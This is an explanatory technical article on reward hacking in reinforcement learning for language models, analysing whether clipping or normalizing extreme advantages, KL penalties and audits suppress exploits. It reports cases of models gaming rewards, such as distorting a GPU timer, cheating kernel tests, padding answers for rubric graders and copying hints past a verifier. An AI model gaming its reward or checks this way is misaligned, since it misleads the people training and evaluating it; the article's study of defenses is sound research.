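# Downweighting anomalously high-advantage actions as a defense against reward exploitation

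## How a training update reinforces an exploit

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an action, some procedure gives that action a numerical reward, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-reward actions more likely. For a language model, the action is usually a complete response to a prompt. Developers apply reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text, to make it more helpful or better at mathematics and code.

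The reward in training is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. An exploit is an action that earns a high proxy reward through a flaw in that reward rather than by doing the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Training strengthens an action in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the expected reward, so an exploit that scores far above everything else is also strengthened far more. Several methods try to limit this effect by clipping, normalizing, trimming or discounting extreme values before they affect the model. Whether this holds back exploits in particular or just slows all learning depends on the arithmetic of the update.

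### The policy gradient

The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution: $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. In one step of training the policy generates several responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$, each response gets a reward $r_j$, and the algorithm moves the parameters along the policy gradient:

$$g = \sum_{j=1}^{K} A_j \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x), \qquad A_j = r_j - b.$$

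The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) splits each term into two parts. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y_j$ more likely. The advantage $A_j$ is a single number that measures how good the response was. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

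The baseline $b$ estimates the policy's expected reward on this prompt. Subtracting it removes a lot of noise from the update and, as long as $b$ does not depend on the response, leaves the update's average direction unchanged. Without a baseline, a task with only positive rewards would push to raise the probability of every response in the batch, including the bad ones.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write out what a small step of size $\eta$ does to one response when its term acts alone:

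$$\Delta \log \pi(y_j \mid x) \approx \eta \, A_j \, \lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x) \rVert^2.$$

The change is proportional to the advantage, so a response with three times the advantage produces three times the change, other things equal. No term in the formula depends on why the reward was high.

### Where rewards come from, and how they go wrong

Rewards for language models mostly come from reward models or verifiers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a network that learns to score responses from pairs in which a person or an AI preferred one response to the other. Its training fits only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero and no upper limit. A verifier is an automated check; *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests. When a verifier returns only 1 or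 0, as it often does, an exploit that passes the check gets the same 1 as a correct answer and does not look unusual.

Reward hacking is training in which the proxy reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. In the first formal definition, Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Over all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Careful reward design alone will therefore rarely rule out reward hacking, which is one motive for building a defense into the update.

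True quality is expensive to measure when it means asking people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the cost with a substitute that most later experiments copy. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward, had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The policy then trained against a proxy only, while the experimenters tracked both scores. The gold reward first rose and later fell as the proxy reward kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold curve fitted

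$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model. Gold reward is still only another model's opinion, so an experiment of this kind cannot reveal a flaw that the gold and proxy models share.

### Eight responses to one prompt

Suppose a policy gives eight responses to a prompt, and they score 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 20. The last response is an exploit with a true quality of 0, and the other seven are honest responses whose scores equal their true quality. With the mean score of 5 as the baseline, the exploit has an advantage of 15, the best honest response has an advantage of 0, and the other six have negative advantages.

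A simple policy illustrates the effect of one update. It chooses among only these eight responses, each with probability 12.5%, and has one adjustable parameter (a logit) per response. A step of size 0.1 along the policy gradient adds a tenth of each response's advantage to its logit. The last two columns show the same step under a correct reward, which gives the exploit 0.

| Proxy reward | Advantage | Probability after one update | Advantage under a correct reward | Probability after that update |
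|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 6.6% | −1.5 | 10.6% |
| 2 (two responses, each) | −3 | 7.3% | −0.5 | 11.8% |
| 3 (two responses, each) | −2 | 8.0% | +0.5 | 13.0% |
| 4 | −1 | 8.9% | +1.5 | 14.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 9.8% | +2.5 | 15.9% |
| 20 (exploit) | +15 | 44.0% | −2.5 | 9.6% |

A single update raises the exploit's share of responses from one in eight to almost one in two. Expected proxy reward rises from 5 to 10.5 while expected true quality falls from 2.5 to about 1.7, which is reward hacking. Training on the correct reward would have raised expected true quality to about 2.7. The best honest response becomes less likely even though its advantage is 0, because probabilities must sum to one and the exploit has taken a larger share.

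The exploit also does harm by raising the mean score used as the baseline from 2.9, the average of the seven honest responses, to 5. The update therefore pushes down responses that scored 3 and 4, even though they were above average among the honest ones.

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behavior, and optimizing the proxy must lead to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. In this example, the second condition holds after one step. The first fails if the reference policy produces the exploit one time in eight, because the correlation across the eight responses is negative. It becomes positive once the exploit makes up less than about 3% of responses. The example therefore best represents a batch in which a rare exploit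 has turned up, or a run in which the exploit has already begun to spread.

### How PPO and GRPO compute the advantage

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, uses a second network, called the value function, to predict the reward still to come. This prediction is the baseline, and the advantage is roughly the reward received minus the prediction. A learned baseline can be out of date. If the value function had been trained only on honest responses to the prompt above, it would predict about 2.9, and the exploit's advantage would be 17.1 instead of 15.

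PPO is also known for clipping, and the name invites a misunderstanding. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, clip the probability ratio $\rho$, the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. They leave the advantage alone. The objective for one action is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

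with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Once an action with positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was, its gradient vanishes for the rest of that batch. The first gradient step on a batch always starts from a ratio of 1, so the full advantage of 15 applies there. In the example, clipping would hold the exploit near 15% for one batch, and the next batch would start from 15%. At 20% growth per batch the exploit passes 44% after seven batches. Schulman and colleagues wanted stable training, and they got it: on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82 and the version with no clipping or penalty −0.39. Exploits were not the target.

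Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of PPO, does away with the value function. It generates a group of responses to one prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The eight scores have a standard deviation of 5.8. Dividing the advantages by it reduces the exploit's to 2.6 and the worst response's to −0.7, while the best honest response's stays at 0. This limits how large any one advantage can get, but it shrinks the whole group by the same factor, so the exploit's advantage is still almost four times the next largest in magnitude.

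*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives another reason not to divide by the standard deviation. It is small for prompts on which nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail, so the division gives those prompts extra weight. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean, as the table above does. Lambert points out that dropping the division also removes the extra weight from hard prompts on which only a few responses succeed, and the model may have the most to learn from these.

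### The KL penalty

Most RLHF systems already contain a brake. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

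where $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. The reasoning is that a reward model is most reliable on text like the text it learned from, so a policy that stays near its starting point should meet fewer flaws.

The penalty suppresses useful learning along with the exploit. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \, e^{r/\beta}$. In the example, where all eight responses start equally likely, keeping the exploit to at most twice the probability of the best honest response takes a $\beta$ of about 21.6. At that strength, the best honest response ends up only 1.2 times as likely as the worst one, so the penalty also prevents nearly all of the improvement that training was meant to produce.

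Gao and colleagues similarly found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. Training settled at a shorter distance, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. True improvement grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. The sensible limit on divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

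Training with verifiers often omits the KL penalty. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models removed it as runs grew longer, partly because verifiable rewards seemed less prone to this kind of failure. Without the penalty, limiting how strongly an update reinforces an exploit depends more on how the advantages are handled.

### Where a method can step in

The defense shrinks the update when an action's advantage is anomalously high. In the example, seven scores lie between 1 and 5 and the exploit scores 20, so the defense would weaken the update that reinforces the exploit. But if the 20 had come from a real breakthrough on a hard problem, the same rule would have weakened the most useful update in the batch.

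A designer can apply the downweighting at four points in the calculation. One is the reward, before the baseline is subtracted. Capping rewards at 10 lowers the mean to 3.75, which gives the exploit an advantage of 6.25 and the best honest response an advantage of +1.25. Another is the advantage, after the baseline is subtracted. Capping it at 5 leaves the best honest response at 0 and the response scoring 4 at −1. Both caps lead to the same probabilities in the eight-response policy, because only differences between advantages count when the batch contains every possible response. The choice matters for a language model because it has far more possible responses than a batch can hold, and the sign of an advantage then helps determine whether a response gains or loses probability relative to all the others.

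Another method leaves rewards and advantages unchanged and multiplies a response's whole term in the gradient by a weight. Giving the exploit a weight of one third has the same effect as capping its advantage at 5, but the weight can depend on something other than the advantage's size. Ono and colleagues, for example, base it on how easily a small change in the reward model would flip the advantage's sign. The last option is to estimate how reliable each reward is and train on a conservative value for it. If this lowered the exploit's reward from 20 to 4, the mean reward would be 3, the exploit's advantage would be 1 and the best honest response's would be 2. With these numbers, this is the only one of the four interventions that ranks an honest response first, and it needs information that the eight scores do not contain.

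If any of these methods reduces reward hacking in an experiment, there are two possible explanations. The method may suppress exploits selectively, making them rarer while the policy learns correct behavior as fast as before. Or it may slow learning overall, as a smaller step size would. Cutting the step size in the example from 0.1 to 0.02 makes the gain after one update look large, with the exploit at 16.8% instead of 44%. But true quality still falls from 2.5 to 2.4, and further updates will continue in the same direction.

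Comparing two runs after the same number of updates cannot show whether a method selectively suppresses the exploit or only slows learning, because the slower run will look safer either way. A better test, suggested by Gao and colleagues' treatment of the KL penalty, is to plot gold reward against KL divergence from the starting model. A method that only slows learning moves the policy along the same curve more slowly, while selective suppression should raise the curve. The same experiments showed that training algorithms differ greatly in how much KL divergence they use, so the highest gold reward each run reaches is a useful second check.

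## When an exploit stands out by its advantage and when it does not

Downweighting anomalous advantages relies on real exploits standing out as clearly as the one in the eight-response example. Some do, mostly when the reward has no upper limit. With a pass-or-fail verifier, no rule based on the advantage alone can distinguish an exploit from a correct answer in the same group.

### Heavy-tailed reward error

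Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the clearest theoretical reason to worry about extreme rewards. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the error. The result of optimizing $U$ depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large values become improbable. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential:

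$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0.$$

Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any reward target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy meets both. Their construction leaves the reference model almost unchanged and raises the probability of responses scoring above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the expected reward. The KL cost is at most about

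$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{1}{\Pr(U > t)},$$

and it shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, because with a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

For example, a policy can raise its expected reward by about 1 by giving probability 1 in 1,000 to responses scoring above 1,000. If the reference model exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, a heavy tail, this change requires 0.024 nats of KL divergence. Giving probability one in a million to responses scoring above a million gives the same gain with only 0.001 nats. With the lighter tail $e^{-t}$, either change requires about 1 nat.

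If the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility is light-tailed, such a policy earns unlimited proxy reward while its true utility stays at the reference model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow during training.

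The result for light tails is much more favorable. If $X$ and $V$ are independent and both light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit, and $U$ has a continuous distribution, then the true utility of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence is a strong assumption. In the paper's counterexample, $V$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has mean zero at every value of $V$ and varies only when $V$ is between −1 and 1. Selecting for very high proxy reward then favors mediocre responses with large positive errors, and the expected utility falls to 0, the average without selection.

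A different penalty can handle some heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right].$$

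The Rényi divergence averages a power of the probability ratio, while the KL divergence averages its logarithm, so the Rényi divergence rises sharply when a nearly impossible response becomes merely rare. At order 2, it is 17.8 nats for the policy in the illustration, whose KL divergence is 0.024 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence bounds the expected reward for tails of the form $e^{-t^\theta}$, including heavy ones. In their experiments, higher orders also kept proxy and gold rewards in better agreement than a KL penalty did.

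A bounded reward also rules out catastrophic Goodhart, which is an argument for capping rewards. But Kwa and colleagues warn that if true utility is itself heavy-tailed, the cap introduces a new error. In their example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### Do reward models produce outliers?

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were also light-tailed.

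Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 in expected reward. That is far less reward for the same divergence than in the heavy-tailed case. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and two models are little evidence about reward models in general. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed.

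If reward models are light-tailed, the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think error and utility depend on each other, so features that raise the proxy score too much may also make a response worse. This kind of reward hacking doesn't require extreme scores. A policy can drift toward moderately overrated responses, which a rule that targets outliers would mostly miss.

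Exploits with extreme scores are more likely when the reward measures an open-ended quantity such as speed. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster GPU programs, with execution speed as the reward. The model found that it could distort the timer by creating extra CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work on the GPU. The benchmark showed an 18-fold speedup although the computation ran no faster.

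The timing trick's 18-fold speedup is clearly an outlier against the system's median of 1.42. But the same system sped up one task 64-fold by replacing a full matrix multiplication with element-wise operations, and its best result was 120-fold. A single cap low enough to limit the timing trick would also have limited the system's best legitimate results. The trick might still stand out among attempts at the same task, but so would the 64-fold improvement when the model first found it.

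### Pass or fail in a group of eight

With a binary reward, the advantages in a group depend only on the fraction $p$ of responses that the verifier accepts. GRPO gives each accepted response $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each rejected one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Three groups of eight responses illustrate how this affects the advantage an exploit receives.

| Accepted responses | Rejected responses | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
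|---|---|---|---|
| 1 breakthrough or 1 exploit | 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 correct and 2 exploits | 3 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 exploits | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone success gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the model has solved a hard problem for the first time or exploited a flaw in the test suite. Capping advantages at 1 would weaken both equally. In the mixed group, the exploits and the correct responses all get 0.77, so the cap doesn't affect them.

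Once seven of the eight responses exploit the verifier, each has an advantage of only 0.38. The one rejected response now has the anomalous value, and it may be an honest attempt that failed. A cap on magnitude would reduce the penalty on that response and leave the exploits' advantages unchanged. If the eighth response also exploits the verifier, all advantages are 0 and the update neither strengthens nor weakens the exploit. An exploit under a binary reward therefore has its largest advantage when it is rare, so a defense based on advantage has to act before the exploit becomes common.

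The lone exploit does occur in practice. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) also trained models to write GPU programs, using GRPO with 16 responses per task and a score of 0 for any incorrect program. Their first model, with 7 billion parameters, was too weak for the tasks. When its honest attempts failed, only programs that cheated earned a reward, and normalization reinforced them disproportionately. In a group of 16, the only response with a nonzero score gets an advantage of 3.87, whatever the score is. The researchers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which succeeded honestly more often, and added strict checks for cheating, but neither remedy involved the size of the advantage.

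### Partial credit and small exploits

Reward hacking can also occur without outliers when rewards range from 0 to 1. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. A second language model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A sample of the rubrics averaged 26 criteria per prompt, so wrongly crediting one criterion of average weight adds about 0.04 to the reward.

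These small errors accumulated. At regular intervals, the researchers had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) check the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. With the weak grader GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Typical errors included crediting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic.

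Better grading did not fully solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with the stronger grader, three judges preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The exploit is a habit of adding material, so it can occur without any single answer getting an unusual score.

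All of these judges are still language models. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided that limitation with a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to cite the features of a request that explained why an access-control system allowed or blocked it. The program lists every minimal set of features sufficient for the decision, and the true reward is higher when the model cites more of the relevant features and fewer irrelevant ones.

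One of their proxies checked only whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight features when three were enough. After 150 steps, the proxy reward on held-out cases was 0.94, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward with the same random seed raised the true reward to 0.838. In 68 of the 150 steps, all responses in the group earned the same proxy reward, so their advantages were zero and the update could not correct the padding, just as it could not correct a group of eight exploits.

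An even simpler proxy checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Its reward reached the maximum almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. True reward ended at 0.714, slightly below where it began.

### How exploits spread without a larger advantage

If correct responses and exploits receive the same advantage, some other factor must determine which of them gains. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive that factor for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is training against a verifier. They assume exact gradient steps of infinitesimal size and a fixed pass-or-fail verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones.

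The analysis divides responses into correct ones ($G$), exploits that the verifier accepts ($H$), and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, $\bar{s}$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely. If $q$ is the share of exploits among accepted responses, that share grows exactly when

$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)^\top(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

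Moya and colleagues call the product on the left correctness-to-hack leakage. It can be positive or negative, and it is positive when the direction that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct responses. The term with $q$, the hack bias, is never negative. For fixed gradients, it increases with the share of exploits because exploits then contribute more of the reward gradient, so growth in that share can reinforce itself.

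In the mixed group of eight, suppose the policy has a separate logit for each response, as in the earlier example. The hack bias is then 1/3 and the leakage is −1/3. They cancel, so correct responses and exploits both become more likely and their ratio stays at 3 to 2.

Now suppose the two exploits are versions of one trick and share a single logit, so reinforcing either one also reinforces the other. The hack bias rises to 0.53 while the leakage stays at −0.33, so the exploits become more likely even though they are in the minority and have the same advantage as the correct responses. Something similar seems plausible in a language model, where one trick may work on many prompts while correct answers require different work each time.

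A rising share of exploits among accepted responses does not immediately reduce the number of correct responses, because the verifier may be accepting more responses overall. Correctness falls when $p\dot{q} > (1-q)\dot{p}$, where $p$ is the acceptance probability, $q$ is the exploit share of accepted responses, and dots denote rates of change. Moya and colleagues simulated a small task in which the verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses. Correctness rose throughout the run when exploits initially made up 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell from the beginning when they made up 50%.

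### What the training record cannot reveal

A more elaborate rule might use everything that training produces, not only advantages. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of prompts, responses, verifier decisions, probabilities and gradients is not enough for a guarantee. The proofs work by swapping the labels of accepted responses.

The verifier accepts five responses in the mixed group, labeled A to E. Perhaps A, B and C are correct and D and E are exploits, or perhaps the reverse. The verifier accepts the same five in either case, so a training procedure that makes the same random choices produces the same record.

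- **Detection (Proposition 4.1).** There is also a world in which all five responses are correct, again with the same record. An alarm based on the record goes off equally often whether or not exploits exist, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
- **Identification (Proposition 4.2).** Any judgment about response A is right in one of the swapped worlds and wrong in the other. In at least one of them, the probability of error is at least one half. Knowing that some exploits exist does not help.
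- **Selective control (Proposition 4.3).** An update that makes D and E less likely and A, B and C no less likely removes exploits in the first world and correct responses in the second. No rule based on the record can guarantee fewer exploits and no loss of correct responses in both.

Clipping and normalizing advantages use only information in the record, so Proposition 4.3 applies to them under a binary verifier. Moya and colleagues explicitly apply it to KL penalties and to gradient regularization, which penalizes large reward gradients. In a simulation that began with equal numbers of correct responses and exploits, the strongest gradient regularization achieved selective control in fewer than a quarter of the recorded moments under the original labeling and in none under the swapped labeling. Without regularization, selective control occurred in none of the moments under the original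 labeling and in all of them under the swapped labeling.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee across all labelings consistent with the verifier, but a method can still work on a particular task if prior knowledge excludes the labelings on which it fails. Downweighting large advantages excludes such labelings by assuming that a success far above the rest of its group is more likely to be an exploit than a breakthrough. This assumption may hold on tasks where honest success is nearly impossible, as with the weak model in Kevin. It will fail on tasks that are hard but within reach, and the scores are not enough to tell which kind of task it is.

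A signal from the policy itself can also be informative. Mahmoud and colleagues had their model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same answers were without it. Within each run, this gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the stronger judges' scores, and under the weak grader it stopped improving at about the same time as those scores. Presumably this works because the model has already learned something about what a good answer contains. The result is consistent with Proposition 4.2, which implies that the probabilities alone cannot guarantee success.

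### What audits add

An audit reveals whether an accepted response is actually correct, for instance through a human check or a more expensive test. It rules out every labeling that disagrees with the answer. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate $h$, the gradient of the total probability of exploits, and add a correction to the ordinary update:

$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g^\top h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g\right),$$

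where $g$ is the gradient of the verifier's reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Subtracting the component along $g$ makes the correction perpendicular to the reward gradient, so to first order it does not change how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted response is either correct or an exploit, so any probability that the correction takes from exploits goes to correct responses. It must be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pressure toward exploits.

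One test used Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace six digits according to given rules, producing a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint passed the check. Correct answers and copied hints always had the same advantage within a group, so no cap on advantage could downweight the exploit without equally downweighting correct answers.

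| Training | Responses accepted | Responses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of only 72 correctness labels per run. Most of the benefit came from these labels rather than the projection. Subtracting $h$ without removing the component along $g$ learned more slowly at first but ended slightly better, with 98.4% correct under full auditing. The task was well suited to audits because the labels were exact and 39% of the initial responses were already exploits. A random audit would seldom catch a rare exploit, so the estimate of $h$ would be noisy.

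Correctness labels can also expose a bad verifier before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations with known true rewards and measured how often each proxy ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The proxy that checked only the decision made this mistake 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and the one that encouraged padding made it 20.8% of the time. Proxies that gave wrong scores but mostly kept the right order did little harm in training. In ten further runs with a different implementation, training on the padding proxy always led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, by 0.02 to 0.10. The gap had been 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

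## Reward clipping in Atari games

Researchers first capped rewards in deep reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to exploits. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned seven Atari 2600 games from screen pixels. The reward was the change in the game score. During training, Mnih et al. replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. The 2015 version of DQN clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect because Atari scores change by whole numbers.

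### One step size for every game

DQN does not adjust a policy's probabilities directly. It learns an action value $Q(s, a)$, a prediction of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and then mostly picks the action with the highest value. Each later reward counts for a little less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. After an action with reward $r$ leads to situation $s'$, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference (TD) error

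$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

and changes the parameters by $\alpha \, \delta \, \nabla Q(s, a)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The TD error has much the same role as the advantage in a policy gradient.

A game with rewards a thousand times larger produces errors a thousand times larger. The effect is worse in a deep network. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that the weights of the last layer also grow with the rewards, so the updates to the layers below grow with the square of the reward scale. Maximum scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

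Mnih and colleagues wanted one network and one set of hyperparameters for all their games, so they clipped rewards to limit the size of the error derivatives and make a single learning rate workable. They foresaw the drawback that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. They did not present clipping as a defense against exploits. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), a refinement of DQN that trains more often on surprising experiences, kept the clipping "for stability reasons".

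The 2015 DQN also clipped the TD error to between −1 and 1, which is closer to capping an advantage and has a different effect from clipping the reward. Suppose an action always earns 20 and ends the game, its estimated value starts at 0, and each visit moves the estimate by a tenth of the error. Without clipping, the estimate is within 1 point of the true value after 29 visits. With the error clipped at 1, this takes 190 visits, so clipping the error only delays learning in this example. Clipping the reward to 1 changes the agent's objective, so the estimate settles at 1 however long training lasts.

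### Frequency instead of score

When all positive rewards are clipped to 1, the agent maximizes how often it scores rather than how many points it earns. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, many times the value of a pellet. Under clipping both are worth 1, so eating two pellets earns more reward than eating a ghost. Van Hasselt and colleagues call clipping a good heuristic for Atari but doubt that it carries over to other domains.

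Reward clipping also fails in some Atari games. In Bowling, the player gets the points for a strike all at once. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that an agent trained with clipped rewards learned to avoid strikes and spares, because knocking the pins down a few at a time produced more separate rewards. Rainbow, a successor of DQN that also clips rewards, scored 30 in Bowling in a comparison by Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*. Random play scored 35 and an average human 161. If the game score is the true objective, then avoiding strikes exploits a flaw that clipping introduced into the reward.

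DQN's limits would stop learning if applied to the eight responses from the first section. All eight scores are at least 1, so each would become 1 and every advantage would be 0. Neither the exploit nor the best honest response would be reinforced. A higher cap keeps the differences between scores below it but erases those between scores above it, a drawback that *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also found when capping a learned reward.

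### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted the stability of clipping without changing the objective. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps the raw rewards and normalizes the learning target $Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$. The network's prediction in points is $\sigma (w^\top \phi(x) + b) + \mu$, where $\phi(x)$ is the output of its last hidden layer. Each update has three steps.

1. Update the running mean and scale of the targets:

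$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\nu - \mu^2}.$$

2. Rescale the last layer so that every prediction in points stays exactly as it was:

$$w \leftarrow \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\, w, \qquad b \leftarrow \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}\, b + \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

3. Train the network's normalized output toward $(Y - \mu)/\sigma$.

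Without the second step, one unusual target would shift the predictions for every situation in the game. The first step lets a huge target enlarge $\sigma$ before the network trains on it. The normalized target cannot exceed $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ in magnitude, whatever the rewards are. With $\beta = 1/8$ this limit is 2.65, the same as the advantage of a lone success in a GRPO group of eight. Both values are bounded because the outlier contributes to the standard deviation that divides it.

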